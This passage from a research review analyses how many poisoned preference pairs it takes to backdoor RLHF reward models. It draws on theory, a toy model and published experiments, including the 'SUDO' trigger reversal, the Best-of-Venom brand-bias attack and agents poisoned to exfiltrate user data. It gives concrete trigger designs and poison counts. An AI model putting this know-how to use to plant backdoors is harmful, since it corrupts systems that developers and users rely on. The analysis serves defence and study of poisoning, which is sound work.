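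The formula estimates the budget poorly, though. The last layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model has 4,096 features, so a linear classifier on top of it has a VC dimension of about 4,100. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives around 41,000 examples before any constant factor, about 200 times the 212 pairs that moved Rando and Tramèr's reward model below chance. The theorem guarantees only that this many examples are enough, so fewer may work. It also assumes that some classifier in the family gets every label right, which no reward model does on preference data.

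The quantity they call memorization capacity is more useful for a risk assessment. It counts how many sets of irrelevant, off-distribution inputs a learner can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the truth on all normal data. In the toy model, this is the freedom to set b. They also describe a case without this freedom. If the trigger changes an input only slightly and the learner's weights have a tight size limit, no classifier within the limit can fit both the clean and the poisoned data without error, so a contaminated training set causes persistent training loss. In the toy model, capping the size of b below m₀ would make reversal impossible at any k.

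Without such limits, the number of poisoned examples can fall to one. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can install a backdoor in regularised linear models and in a common type of neural network, even if the attacker knows only coarse facts about the data and training. One poisoned example is also enough in the toy model if training runs to convergence instead of stopping after one pass. With no weight decay and no honest pairs containing the trigger, one wrong label would keep lowering b indefinitely.

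In the bound for linear classifiers, the magnitude that the single poisoned sample must have grows with the number of clean samples multiplied by the clean data's overlap with the poison's direction. This product is the linear-model counterpart of fN. If the overlap is zero, the required magnitude does not depend on dataset size. The proof also lets the sample be as large as necessary, but an annotator cannot scale up a word in a prompt in the same way.

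The result in Seddik and Seddik (2026), *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, does not favour the count hypothesis, although it may seem to. They solve a single-neuron classifier exactly and ask how strong a trigger must be to work at poison fraction π. As π falls, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) without feature learning, when the model's internal representation stays fixed, but only as π^(−1/4) with feature learning. Cutting the poisoned fraction tenfold therefore requires a trigger 3.2 times as strong without feature learning and 1.8 times as strong with it. Their experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets gave slopes close to both predictions.

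They present this as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' near-constant count. But in their formula, success depends on π multiplied by the fourth power of the trigger strength, so for a fixed trigger the required π is fixed and the required number of poisoned samples grows in proportion to N. A constant count would need the trigger to get stronger as the dataset grows. The required number grows with N because they assume that clean inputs vary in every direction, including the trigger's. Every clean sample therefore adds to the penalty for reacting to the trigger, and the case f = 0 cannot arise.

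### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) appears to contradict the count hypothesis. It proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to predict accurately, then no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned samples in a training set of size N, up to a constant factor. The number of poisoned samples a defence can tolerate would therefore grow in proportion to the dataset.

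The formal statement concerns a single test input, and n is the smallest number of training samples with which some learner gets that input right with at least a fixed probability. For any learner trained on N samples, an adversary who changes about N/n of them on average can reduce its accuracy on that input to the level of guessing. The adversary knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove samples. The statement doesn't require a trigger, so it covers backdoors along with other kinds of poisoning. The general claim is still a conjecture, proved only in particular cases, such as classes that follow Gaussian distributions of equal spread.

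N/n limits how much poison the best possible defence could survive, so ordinary training may fail with far less without contradicting the conjecture. In the toy model, a learner that ignored the trigger would judge triggered prompts as accurately as ordinary ones, and poison could harm it only by corrupting *a*. Plain loss minimisation does not ignore the trigger, and it fails after about 160 poisoned pairs at any N.

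One of the proved cases matches the rule about trigger-bearing pairs. In that case, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. Only honest examples of an input therefore counteract poisoned examples of it. If there are M equally likely inputs, each appears about N/M times in the training set, and the lethal dose for any one of them is proportional to N/M, which is fN with f = 1/M.

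The conjecture also suggests how a developer could use a larger dataset to tolerate more poisoned comparisons. Deep Partition Aggregation, an existing defence, splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote, so one poisoned sample can corrupt at most one model. Suppose that a usable reward model needs 5,000 comparisons. A dataset of 425,000 would give 85 models, and if they all agreed on a pair, 42 insertions or removals could not change the result. With 4,250,000 comparisons, the figure would be 425. A flipped label counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested the idea on image classifiers, where more data-efficient training doubled or tripled the guaranteed tolerance. To use this defence, a developer of reward models would have to train many weaker models.

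### Bounds for preference data

Two theoretical papers deal with preference data directly, though neither models a trigger.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to make the trained policy match a chosen target everywhere. This is much harder than reversing a judgement when one word is present. The paper's attacker can construct response pairs with whatever features are needed, which a hired annotator cannot do.

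For RLHF with rewards that are linear in fixed features, there is a known attack whose size grows linearly with the clean dataset. This is only an upper bound, so fewer poisoned pairs might also be enough. There is also a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the number of clean pairs from a fixed quantity, so it is negative and rules nothing out once the clean dataset is large. The two bounds match only when there is no clean data, and the count then depends on the strength of the regularisation and on how far the target policy is from the starting one.

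A constant count and a constant fraction both fit between these limits, but the derivation is more informative. Before simplification, the number of added pairs in the RLHF result is proportional to how strongly the training loss on the existing data pulls a model at the attacker's target away from it. If the target differs from the honest model only in features that no clean pair uses, the clean pairs add no pull, and their number drops out of the expression, leaving the regularisation term. If the target changes features that clean pairs do use, each of those pairs adds to the pull. The toy model has the same two cases.

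Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator who can change labels and nothing else. They look for the smallest number of flips that would produce a given target reward model. Their analysis first takes the reward model's internal features as fixed, trains only the final layer, and treats labels as adjustable probabilities instead of yes-or-no choices. Under those conditions the cost is at least

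(sum of the squared entries of v) / (largest entry of v in absolute value)

where v lists, for every pair in the dataset, the part of the required change in label probability that the features can register. If v is 0.1 on 1,000 pairs and zero on the rest, the bound is 10 / 0.1 = 100 flips.

In the toy model, bringing the triggered margin to zero means lowering the probability that labels favour the better response from 0.73 to 0.5 on each of the fN trigger-bearing pairs. So v is 0.23 on those pairs and zero elsewhere, and the bound is 0.23 × fN. For f = 1%, that is about 98 flips at N = 42,500 and about 980 at N = 425,000.

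These are less than a quarter of the 425 and 4,250 given earlier. Flipping an honest label removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one, which halves the number needed. The rest of the reduction comes from noise in the honest labels. The numbers grow with N in the same way, because an attacker who can only change labels is limited to prompts that already contain the trigger.

Kusaka and colleagues also found that the number of flips an attacker needs depends on the ratio of data to features. When a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, different sets of flips produce the same reward model, and some of these sets are smaller. They started from an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make responses longer and computed how many of the flips could be dropped. On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, 20% to 30% could be dropped, depending on the model, and on one of 73,907 pairs, 8% to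 13%. None could be dropped on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where holding back a fifth for testing left fewer training pairs than any of the models has features. The smaller set of flips sometimes had a weaker effect. On the largest dataset, the increase in response length fell from 55% to 27% for one of the three models.

When a reward model's features are fixed, reaching a given target takes more poisoning if the set of features is richer. This result does not hold when training can change the features, as it does in practice, so it does not show that bigger reward models are harder to poison. When features can change, Kusaka and colleagues can give only a worst-case minimum for the poisoning needed, which they describe as probably too pessimistic for the defender.

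### Where real reward models depart from the toy

A neural network uses the same weights to process the trigger word and every other word, so clean pairs that never contain the trigger still affect the model's response to it. Even a string absent from all honest prompts then behaves as if f were slightly above zero. If each clean pair had a thousandth of the effect of a pair containing the trigger, the 0.1% row of the table would apply, and the number of poisoned pairs needed would begin to grow noticeably at a dataset size somewhere between 42,500 and 425,000 pairs. The size of this effect in a real reward model is unknown, and it determines how large the dataset can get before the number needed stops being constant.

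Regularisation also makes the number of poisoned pairs needed depend on N. Training code normally averages the loss over examples, so k poisoned pairs carry a weight of k/N, while weight decay keeps the same strength λ at any dataset size. The two balance at a margin of zero when k = 2λm₀N. With λ = 0.001 and m₀ = 1, that is 0.2% of the data, or 85 pairs at N = 42,500 and 850 at N = 425,000. If the developer summed the loss instead, as Nika and colleagues do, k would not depend on N.

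This correction is probably small for short training runs. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a typical optimiser shrinks the weights by about 0.5% over 5,000 steps and about 40% over 500,000. Regularisation can also change which poisoned examples matter. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), which analyses regularised linear models whose dimension grows with the data, notes that a stronger training trigger can reduce the influence of poisoned samples by making them easier to classify. The factor σ(m) has a similar effect in the toy model, since pairs the model already fits barely change it.

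The toy model's 160 is a number of exposures, so it could mean 160 pairs seen once or 80 pairs seen twice. A developer who trains for more epochs on a small dataset and fewer on a large one would see the required number of poisoned pairs rise with N, even though dilution did not cause the increase.

Batch size has a similar effect. A poisoned pair in a batch of 64 gets an eighth of the weight it would get in a batch of 8, so at the same learning rate, s is eight times smaller and the predicted count rises from 160 to about 1,300. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which offsets some of this increase. Optimisers such as Adam complicate the prediction by rescaling each parameter's update according to its recent gradients. If an experiment changes N, the batch size and the learning rate together, researchers cannot attribute a change in the count to any one of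 them.

Real pairs also differ from one another. In the toy model every triggered judgement flips at the same moment, but a real reward model has margins of many sizes, and the small ones flip first. That would produce the partial reversals that Rando and Tramèr measured. The toy model also leaves out random variation between runs, which can be large near the threshold. In *SilentCall*, whether a backdoor installed at a borderline poison count depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict which runs would end up with one.

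## Experiments on preference datasets of different sizes

According to the toy model, the number of poisoned pairs needed does not depend on dataset size if honest prompts never contain the trigger. Testing this requires training reward models on datasets of different sizes. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest published experiment, in which two preference datasets were poisoned, one eight times as large as the other. The attack was about equally strong on both, although the poisoned share of the larger dataset was less than a quarter of that of the smaller one. But the planted behaviour was not a backdoor of the kind described so far, and the two datasets differ in more than size.

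### A favoured name instead of a secret word

The attacker in this experiment wants the reward model to favour responses that mention a chosen entity in a chosen sentiment, such as praise for Coca-Cola or criticism of Shell. Baumgärtner and colleagues used six entities and two sentiments, which makes twelve planted behaviours, and trained a separate reward model for each one on each dataset. They added three kinds of poisoned pair to the honest data:

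- a response with the wanted mention beats the response that people had rejected;
- the wanted mention beats a mention in the opposite sentiment;
- the rejected response beats a mention in the opposite sentiment.

The first kind teaches the model to like the name, and the other two teach it to care about the sentiment.

The entity is a trigger only in a loose sense, and "planted bias" is a better description. The entity's presence changes the scores, but it appears in the response, not the prompt, and honest pairs may contain it too. Baumgärtner and colleagues write that their attack "does not assume a trigger word".

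The planted bias is also probably easier to learn than a prompt trigger. When a name appears in only one of the two responses, the reward model can learn to give that response a bonus, whereas a prompt trigger requires it to learn a different ranking rule for prompts that contain the trigger. The poison counts in this experiment are therefore a poor guide to how many pairs a prompt trigger needs, though the way they change with dataset size may be similar.

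The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter language model from Google. It was trained for one epoch on each dataset with the same batch size and learning rate, so each poisoned pair was used once, at the same nominal step size. This removes two of the complications found in the toy model.

### 2,000 pairs in 44,000 against 3,500 in 349,000

The smaller dataset was helpful-base, the part of Anthropic's data that Rando and Tramèr left unpoisoned, with 43,835 training pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 poisoned pairs, or 4.6% of the original number. The larger was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from votes on Reddit replies and has 348,718 training pairs. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to it, or 1.0%.

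The main test compares the response containing the wanted mention with the response people originally preferred, a pairing that never occurs in the training data. The mention win rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the response with the mention higher. Averaged over the twelve behaviours, it was 87.8% on helpful-base and 89.8% on SHP, compared with 22.2% and 64.7% for reward models trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs was about 72% with and without poison.

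If only the fraction of poisoned comparisons mattered, the SHP models should have finished well behind, but they finished two points ahead. This supports the count hypothesis only weakly, because the count also rose, from 2,000 to 3,500. If the required count is proportional to N^α, where N is the dataset size, a 1.75-fold rise over an eightfold increase in N corresponds to α of about 0.27. The required count would then grow with N, but less than proportionally.

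The clean models also had very different baselines. The SHP model already preferred the mention in nearly two thirds of pairs, so poisoning had to raise that rate by only 25 percentage points, compared with 66 on helpful-base. In log-odds, the scale of the Bradley-Terry margin, the shifts were about 1.6 on SHP and 3.2 on helpful-base. So 1.75 times as many poisoned pairs produced half the shift on SHP, the larger dataset.

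Dilution or the models' different starting points could explain that. The clean SHP model already ranked the wanted mention above the rejected response in 79.9% of test pairs, compared with 57.7% for helpful-base. Most poisoned pairs of the first kind therefore matched the SHP model's existing ranking, and such pairs barely change a model trained with this loss.

### Runs with fewer poisoned pairs

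In an appendix, Baumgärtner and colleagues report runs with less poison. They halved the number of poisoned pairs on helpful-base from 2,000 to 1,000 and cut it to 2,000 on SHP, so the two datasets can be compared at 2,000 pairs. The second column of results is the sentiment win rate, the share of test pairs in which the model scores a mention with the wanted sentiment above one with the opposite sentiment.

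| Dataset | Poisoned pairs | Share of original data | Mention win rate | Sentiment win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful-base | 0 | 0 | 22.2% | 49.7% |
| helpful-base | 1,000 | 2.3% | 86.2% | 57.5% |
| helpful-base | 2,000 | 4.6% | 87.8% | 91.9% |
| SHP | 0 | 0 | 64.7% | 49.3% |
| SHP | 2,000 | 0.6% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| SHP | 3,500 | 1.0% | 89.8% | 91.7% |

The two runs with 2,000 poisoned pairs used the same mix of the three kinds, but N was eight times larger in one than in the other. The mention win rate was 87.8% on the small dataset and 78.7% on the large one, even though the large one started 42 points higher. A rule based only on the number of poisoned pairs would not predict this. The same poison seems to have had less effect when there was more honest data.

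It is hard to tell from the mention win rate how much less. On helpful-base, it barely moved between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, so it may have levelled off at a much lower, untested dose. If the required dose grows in proportion to dataset size, about 250 pairs on helpful-base would match 2,000 on SHP. That is quite possible, so the mention win rate cannot rule out the fraction hypothesis.

The sentiment win rate is the better measure here because it is almost exactly 50% for the clean models on both datasets. Poisoning 2.3% of helpful-base raised it by only eight points, while poisoning 0.6% of SHP raised it by more than 34 points, so the poisoned fraction alone does not determine the effect. The number of poisoned pairs does not fully explain it either, since 2,000 pairs gave a win rate of 91.9% on helpful-base and 83.8% on SHP.

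These figures also give a rough range for α. Helpful-base would need between 1,000 and 2,000 poisoned pairs to reach the 83.8% that SHP reached with 2,000. An eightfold increase in N therefore multiplied the required count by between one and two, which puts α between 0 and about 0.33. If the count had grown in proportion to N, SHP would have needed about 16,000 poisoned pairs to match 2,000 on helpful-base, but 3,500 were enough.

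These experiments are the best evidence so far that the required number of poisoned comparisons grows much more slowly than the dataset. But they cover only two datasets, and the averages hide a large difference between positive and negative targets. With 1,000 poisoned pairs on helpful-base, the sentiment win rate for positive targets was 80.3%, compared with 64.4% for the clean model. For negative targets it barely changed, at 34.7% compared with 35.0%.

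In another set of runs, Baumgärtner and colleagues used only the first kind of poisoned pair, 1,000 on helpful-base and 2,000 on SHP. The mention win rate rose to 99.6% and 98.1%, but the sentiment win rate stayed at 61.5% and 55.9%. The models had learned to reward the name whatever the response said about it. On helpful-base, they ranked even responses that mentioned the name with the unwanted sentiment above the originally preferred ones in more than 99% of pairs.

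A set of 1,000 pairs that all taught one simple lesson produced a higher mention win rate than 1,000 pairs split among three lessons (86.2%). The number of poisoned pairs needed therefore depends on how complicated the planted behaviour is, as well as on the data. Both single-lesson runs had win rates too close to 100% to show any effect of dataset size.

### What else differs between the two datasets

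SHP has eight times as many pairs as helpful-base but slightly fewer prompts. Its 348,718 pairs come from 38,984 prompts, about nine per prompt, because each Reddit question has many replies and the dataset compares them with one another. Helpful-base has one pair per prompt. Pairs that share a prompt also share many of their responses, so they carry less independent information than the same number of unrelated pairs.

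If honest data protects against poison by its variety rather than its amount, the relevant N did not change by a factor of eight in this experiment, and a near-constant count of poisoned comparisons would not be surprising. Wu and colleagues give a related explanation for why flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90 of 30,000, was enough in their language-model test. Their dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so many pairs contain near-copies of the target response, and flipping the labels on those pairs has a large effect.

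The datasets also differ in response length. Responses in helpful-base are short, and adding a mention tends to make them longer. Always choosing the longer response would give a mention win rate of 76.8% on helpful-base and 56.8% on SHP. The poisoned models beat both figures, which Baumgärtner and colleagues take as evidence that length is not the main explanation. But the gap is 11 points on helpful-base and 33 on SHP, so a preference for longer responses could account for more of the result on helpful-base, the smaller dataset.

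The planted preference was also less specific than the attacker intended. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each entity in the test responses with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola. The poisoned models still scored these responses above the originally preferred ones in 63.8% of pairs on helpful-base and 75.4% on SHP. If the clean helpful-base model scores responses with the replacement entities as it scores those with the original ones, more than half of the 66-point gain on helpful-base carried over to entities the attacker never promoted.

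The choice of entity mattered more than the choice of dataset. On helpful-base, the mention win rate ranged from 71.4% for negative mentions of Coca-Cola to 97.0% for positive ones. On SHP, it ranged from 80.4% to 94.6%. Testing twelve behaviours provides some repetition, which Rando and Tramèr's experiment lacks, but it varies only the target, not the random seed or the selection of poisoned prompts. *Pick Your Poison* found that this selection can change the result drastically in fine-tuning. Chance could therefore explain a good deal of a nine-point gap between two datasets, although averaging over twelve models should reduce its effect.

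### Other studies that change the dataset size

No study published by late 2026 appears to vary the poison count and the dataset size separately for a reward model with a trigger, though several come close.

Kusaka and colleagues train linear reward models on synthetic datasets of many sizes, but the attack they start from always flips about a tenth of the labels. Because the number of flips grows with dataset size by design, the experiment does not show whether a fixed number would work at every size.

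In their language-model experiments on real data, they flipped 5% of the labels in two datasets, one of 73,907 pairs and one of 160,800, to make responses longer. That came to about 3,700 and 8,000 flips. If the fraction of flipped labels determined the effect, the effect should be similar on both datasets.

| Model trained with DPO | Increase in response length, 73,907 pairs | Increase in response length, 160,800 pairs |
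|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B | 29% | 108% |
| Llama-2-13B | 25% | 163% |

The effect was larger on the larger dataset for all three models, which fits the idea that the number of flips matters as well as their share. However, the standard errors on the biggest increases are large, 36 points for the 7B model and 55 for the 13B one. The two datasets also differ in content, and length may be easier to shift on one of them. The experiment used no trigger and no separate reward model, so it is weaker evidence than the *Best-of-Venom* comparison, though the result is in the same direction.

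*LLM Hypnosis* comes closest to testing a full grid of dataset sizes and poison shares. It uses datasets of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, with poison shares of mainly 10%, 30% and 40%, and reports sweeps to check that its effects persist across poisoning levels and data scales. However, it applies preference tuning to a language model rather than a reward model. Its poison shares are also far above those at issue for a large preference dataset. Even in the smallest combination, 100 poisoned examples in 1,000, the poison is hardly diluted.

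*POISONBENCH* tests 22 language models on poisoned preference data and finds a log-linear relationship between the attack's effect and the poison ratio. This alone does not show whether the effect depends on the fraction of poisoned comparisons or their count, because the two rise together within one dataset. The finding would favour the fraction only if the curves for different dataset sizes lined up when plotted against the ratio and not when plotted against the count.

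The remaining candidates do not separate the two quantities either:

- Rando and Tramèr raise the poisoned share within one dataset.
- Wu and colleagues set the attacker's budget as a share of each dataset.
- *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) limits its attacker to flipping labels in a fixed dataset.
- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* uses one poisoned dataset for both the reward model and PPO.
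- *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* compares backdoored reward models by architecture.
- *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* uses DPO at a single poisoned share of 10%.

The missing experiment, which would vary the dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, is routine outside preference data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) used 300 poisoned examples as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3,000,000, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed poisoned set could even strengthen a backdoor.

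## Experiments that change the reward model's size or the trigger

Most of the measurements so far come from a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a rare trigger word. Developers use reward models of many sizes, and an attacker could choose a trigger that ordinary users type every day. Several studies have varied the reward model's size or the trigger, but their size comparisons cover a narrow range or a single dose, and most of their trigger comparisons change what the trigger looks like without changing how often honest prompts contain it.

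### 7 billion against 13 billion parameters

Rando and Tramèr repeated their sweep with the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, keeping the dataset, the trigger "SUDO" and the random choice of poisoned pairs. The last column of the table gives the 13B model's triggered accuracy minus the 7B model's at the same dose.

| Poison fraction | Clean accuracy, 13B | Triggered accuracy, 13B | Reversal achieved, 13B | Difference from 7B (points) |
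|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 76.3% | 1% | +3.0 |
| 0.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% | 60% | +2.6 |
| 1% | 75.8% | 42.0% | 66% | −0.3 |
| 3% | 76.4% | 29.5% | 89% | −8.7 |
| 4% | 76.0% | 31.4% | 86% | +1.0 |
| 5% | 77.0% | 28.7% | 89% | +0.5 |
| 10% | 75.2% | 28.4% | 93% | +1.2 |

Triggered accuracy averaged 34.2% for the 13B model and 34.8% for the 7B model over the six poisoned runs. Rando and Tramèr see no clear sign that larger reward models resist poisoning better, but say that confirming this would take experiments with larger models.

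The one large gap, at 3%, probably comes from the 7B model's unusually weak result at that dose. At 4% and above, the 13B model's reversal was slightly less complete, at 86% to 93% compared with 91% to 97% for the 7B model. That could be the start of a trend, but the difference is two or three points of accuracy between single training runs.

The 13B model is only 1.86 times as large as the 7B model, and a change of that size in the number of poisoned pairs needed would not show up in these data. If the number grew in proportion to model size, the 13B model at 1% poison should behave roughly like the 7B model at 0.5%, and at 10% like the 7B model at 5%. The results are close, at 42.0% against 42.5% and 28.4% against 28.2%. If a model twice as large instead needed half as many pairs, the 13B model at 0.5% should match the 7B model at 1%, and at 5% it should match the 7B model at 10%. The gaps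 there are 2.8 and 1.5 points, which is a worse fit, but noise could easily account for it.

Both hypotheses remain possible because the dose-response curve is so flat that a model needing twice as much poison looks much like one that doesn't. Extrapolating to a 70-billion-parameter reward model therefore gives a very wide range. The 212 pairs would become about 2,100 if the number needed grows in proportion to model size, or 21 if it is inversely proportional.

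Theory also doesn't settle whether backdooring a larger reward model takes more or fewer poisoned pairs. In the toy model, a reward model with 76.6% accuracy has a clean margin of about 1.19, compared with 1.0 at 73.1%. Undoing the larger margin takes about 15% more poisoned pairs if each pair has the same effect. But a larger model may learn more from each pair, which would reduce the number needed.

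### A seventyfold range at one dose

An appendix to *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* compares backdoored reward models over a much wider range of sizes, from GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters to LLaMA-7B. Its four preference datasets cover answers to technical questions (StackExchange), translations (WMT), summaries (RealSumm) and paraphrases of tweets (Twitter). The attacker modifies 1% of each training set by putting a trigger in front of a response and labelling it as preferred. The trigger is either the word "GOOD!" or the sentence "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!".

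The attack success rate here is the share of test pairs in which the reward model favours the response people rejected, after the trigger is added to that response.

| Dataset | Word, GPT-2 | Word, LLaMA-7B | Sentence, GPT-2 | Sentence, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 88.6% | 84.3% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| WMT | 85.6% | 86.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| RealSumm | 82.0% | 83.3% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
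| Twitter | 88.4% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| Mean of the four | 86.2% | 85.5% | 89.2% | 88.4% |

The larger model, seventy times the size of the smaller one, was slightly harder to backdoor on StackExchange and Twitter and slightly easier on WMT and RealSumm. The biggest difference was 4.3 points and the means differed by less than one point, so size had no visible effect at this dose.

This shows that 1% is enough for both models, but it doesn't show that they need the same amount. The table could look the same if GPT-2 needed 0.1% and LLaMA-7B needed 0.5%, because all sixteen results lie between 82% and 91%. The amount of poison is also given only as a percentage, without counts to compare with the 212 pairs in the "SUDO" experiment.

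The success rates also start well above zero. The unpoisoned GPT-2 model has 61.3% clean accuracy on StackExchange, so it already scores the rejected response higher in 38.7% of pairs without a trigger. The appendix table omits the unpoisoned models' success rates, so it is unclear how much the words "GOOD!" or "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" raise a response's score without poisoning. The planted behaviour, a bonus for responses that begin with a certain phrase, is probably easier to learn than a reversed ranking.

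With the word trigger, poisoning lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.6 points for GPT-2 and 0.7 for the larger LLaMA-7B. Size mattered much more in a separate test, in which an attacker changes the wording of responses after training. LLaMA-7B was the most robust, followed in order of size by GPT-J-6B, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-2. Resistance to edited inputs therefore poorly predicts resistance to poisoned training data.

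GPT-2 and LLaMA also differ in their pretraining data and design, which may matter more than size. Wang and colleagues unintentionally tested this in experiments without a trigger. They flipped 5% of the labels to make the reward model favour longer responses, then repeated the attack on other base models. With randomly chosen flips, the share of test pairs in which the longer response scored higher rose from 41.5% to 46.1% for LLaMA-7B and from 42.2% to 46.5% for LLaMA-13B. For OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model almost the same size as LLaMA-7B, it rose only from 39.0% to 39.8%. More carefully selected flips raised it by eight or nine points in the two LLaMA models and by one point in OPT.

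### Larger models in poisoned fine-tuning

Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that larger language models were more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning than smaller ones. Those models learned to produce harmful text, whereas a reward model learns to rank two given responses, so the result is a reason to test large reward models, but it doesn't show how vulnerable they are.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, report a similar pattern for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They poisoned 200 of the agents' training examples, 5% of the total, so that a trigger would make the agent send a user's data to an outside server. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on a Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

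Only the step from 3 to 7 billion parameters shows an effect of size, since success can't rise any further after that. Even this effect may reflect a modest difference in how many poisoned examples the models need. In the same tool-calling setting, success went from 1% with 80 poisoned examples to 97% with 100. With such a sharp threshold, if one model needs twice as many poisoned examples as another, their success rates can be completely different at one dose and identical at another.

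Souly and colleagues saw no such advantage for larger models in pretraining, where a near-constant number of poisoned documents backdoored models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. We don't yet know whether reward models follow the fine-tuning pattern or the pretraining one. An experiment could answer this by testing one model family over at least a hundredfold range of sizes, with doses low enough that some of the backdoors fail.

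### Seven strings that all look rare

To test whether the choice of trigger matters, Rando and Tramèr trained further 7B reward models with six strings besides "SUDO":

- a single dollar sign, which is one token;
- an invented word followed by digits;
- a jumble of digits and punctuation;
- "BeHarmfulNow", which describes the planted behaviour;
- a row of five question marks;
- a long made-up compound beginning with "SuperGodMode".

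They found that clean and triggered accuracy followed similar trends for all seven triggers, and that the attack preserved clean accuracy. They conclude that the attack works with any string the attacker chooses. A trigger can be as short as one token, and a string whose meaning matches the planted behaviour has no obvious advantage over a meaningless one.

But the test provides little evidence about whether a trigger's rarity matters. Rando and Tramèr don't report how often each string occurs in honest prompts, and it is reasonable to assume that most don't occur in any. The toy model predicts that triggers absent from honest prompts all need about the same number of poisoned pairs, apart from differences in how easily the reward model recognises them. So the similar curves fit the rule that honest pairs containing the trigger dilute the poison, but we would also expect similar curves if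 frequency made no difference.

The dollar sign and the question marks are possible exceptions, because people do type them. Honest prompts about money may contain a dollar sign, but rarely as the last character, where the attacker puts it. If the reward model learns to react only to a dollar sign at the end of a prompt, the honest examples have little effect. Even if they did have an effect, it might not be visible. In the toy model with 42,500 pairs, a trigger that appears in 1% of honest prompts needs about three times as many poisoned pairs as one that never appears. A threefold shift would be hard to spot on a curve that is nearly flat at low doses, especially with single runs.

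### A common word as the trigger

Wang and colleagues used the trigger "How", which, unlike "SUDO", is common in unpoisoned prompts. At their standard poison share of 5%, the reward model learned only part of the planted preference for longer responses to "How" questions.

After PPO, the policy gave a longer answer than a policy trained on clean data to 70.15% of "How" prompts and 54.37% of the others. The backdoor's effect is this modest gap of 16 points. Answers to "How" prompts grew by 24% on average, from 65 tokens to 81, and answers to other prompts by 14%, from 62 to 71. Some of the planted preference therefore also affected prompts without the trigger, even though the reward model's scores on those prompts had barely changed.

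The reward model's behaviour is consistent with the rule. "How" occurs in less than 25% of the data, so flipping 5% of all labels means flipping more than 20% of the labels on "How" pairs. Each flip changed the preferred response from the shorter one to the longer one. If honest labels on "How" pairs favoured the longer response 33% of the time, as the clean reward model did, then at least 53% of the labels would favour it after the flips. The poisoned reward model favoured the longer response in 58.6% of "How" test pairs with random flips and in 64.8% with selected ones.

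The arithmetic also explains why this trigger requires so many flipped labels. If "How" occurs in close to 25% of the data, flipping 1% of the labels would have raised the longer response's share of wins on "How" pairs only from 33% to about 37%. With "SUDO", poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to push triggered accuracy below 50%, because every pair that contained the word was poisoned. Under the rule, a dataset ten times as large would also take about ten times as many flips.

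This agreement depends on guesses about the honest labels and the exact frequency of "How", and on a single experiment that planted longer responses rather than a reversal of harmlessness. That experiment also differs from the "SUDO" experiment in its dataset, base model and kind of attacker, so the contrast between 212 pairs and 16,500 can't be attributed to trigger frequency alone.

### Angry sentences as triggers

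Dutta and colleagues tested a backdoor aimed at angry users who make violent requests, using "SUDO" as the baseline trigger. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences and added some of them to the poisoned prompts in place of "SUDO". The table shows the share of responses to violent prompts with each trigger that were harmful, after DPO with 1% of the pairs poisoned (about 425).

| Model | "SUDO" | One angry sentence | 100 angry sentences | 100 angry sentences, tested on new ones |
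|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 45.0% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 67.5% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% | 71.7% |

A single angry sentence worked about as well as "SUDO" as a trigger. The rule predicts this, because the exact sentence almost certainly appears in no honest prompts, even though its individual words appear in many.

The results for 100 sentences are harder to explain by counting how often each string appears. Each sentence appeared in only about four poisoned pairs, yet the attack worked about as well as one with a single trigger repeated 425 times. Angry sentences that the models had never seen also activated the backdoor. The models seem to have learned a feature that the sentences share, so all 425 pairs reinforced the same association. If so, the relevant poison count is the number of poisoned pairs with that feature, and these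 compete with the honest pairs that also have it.

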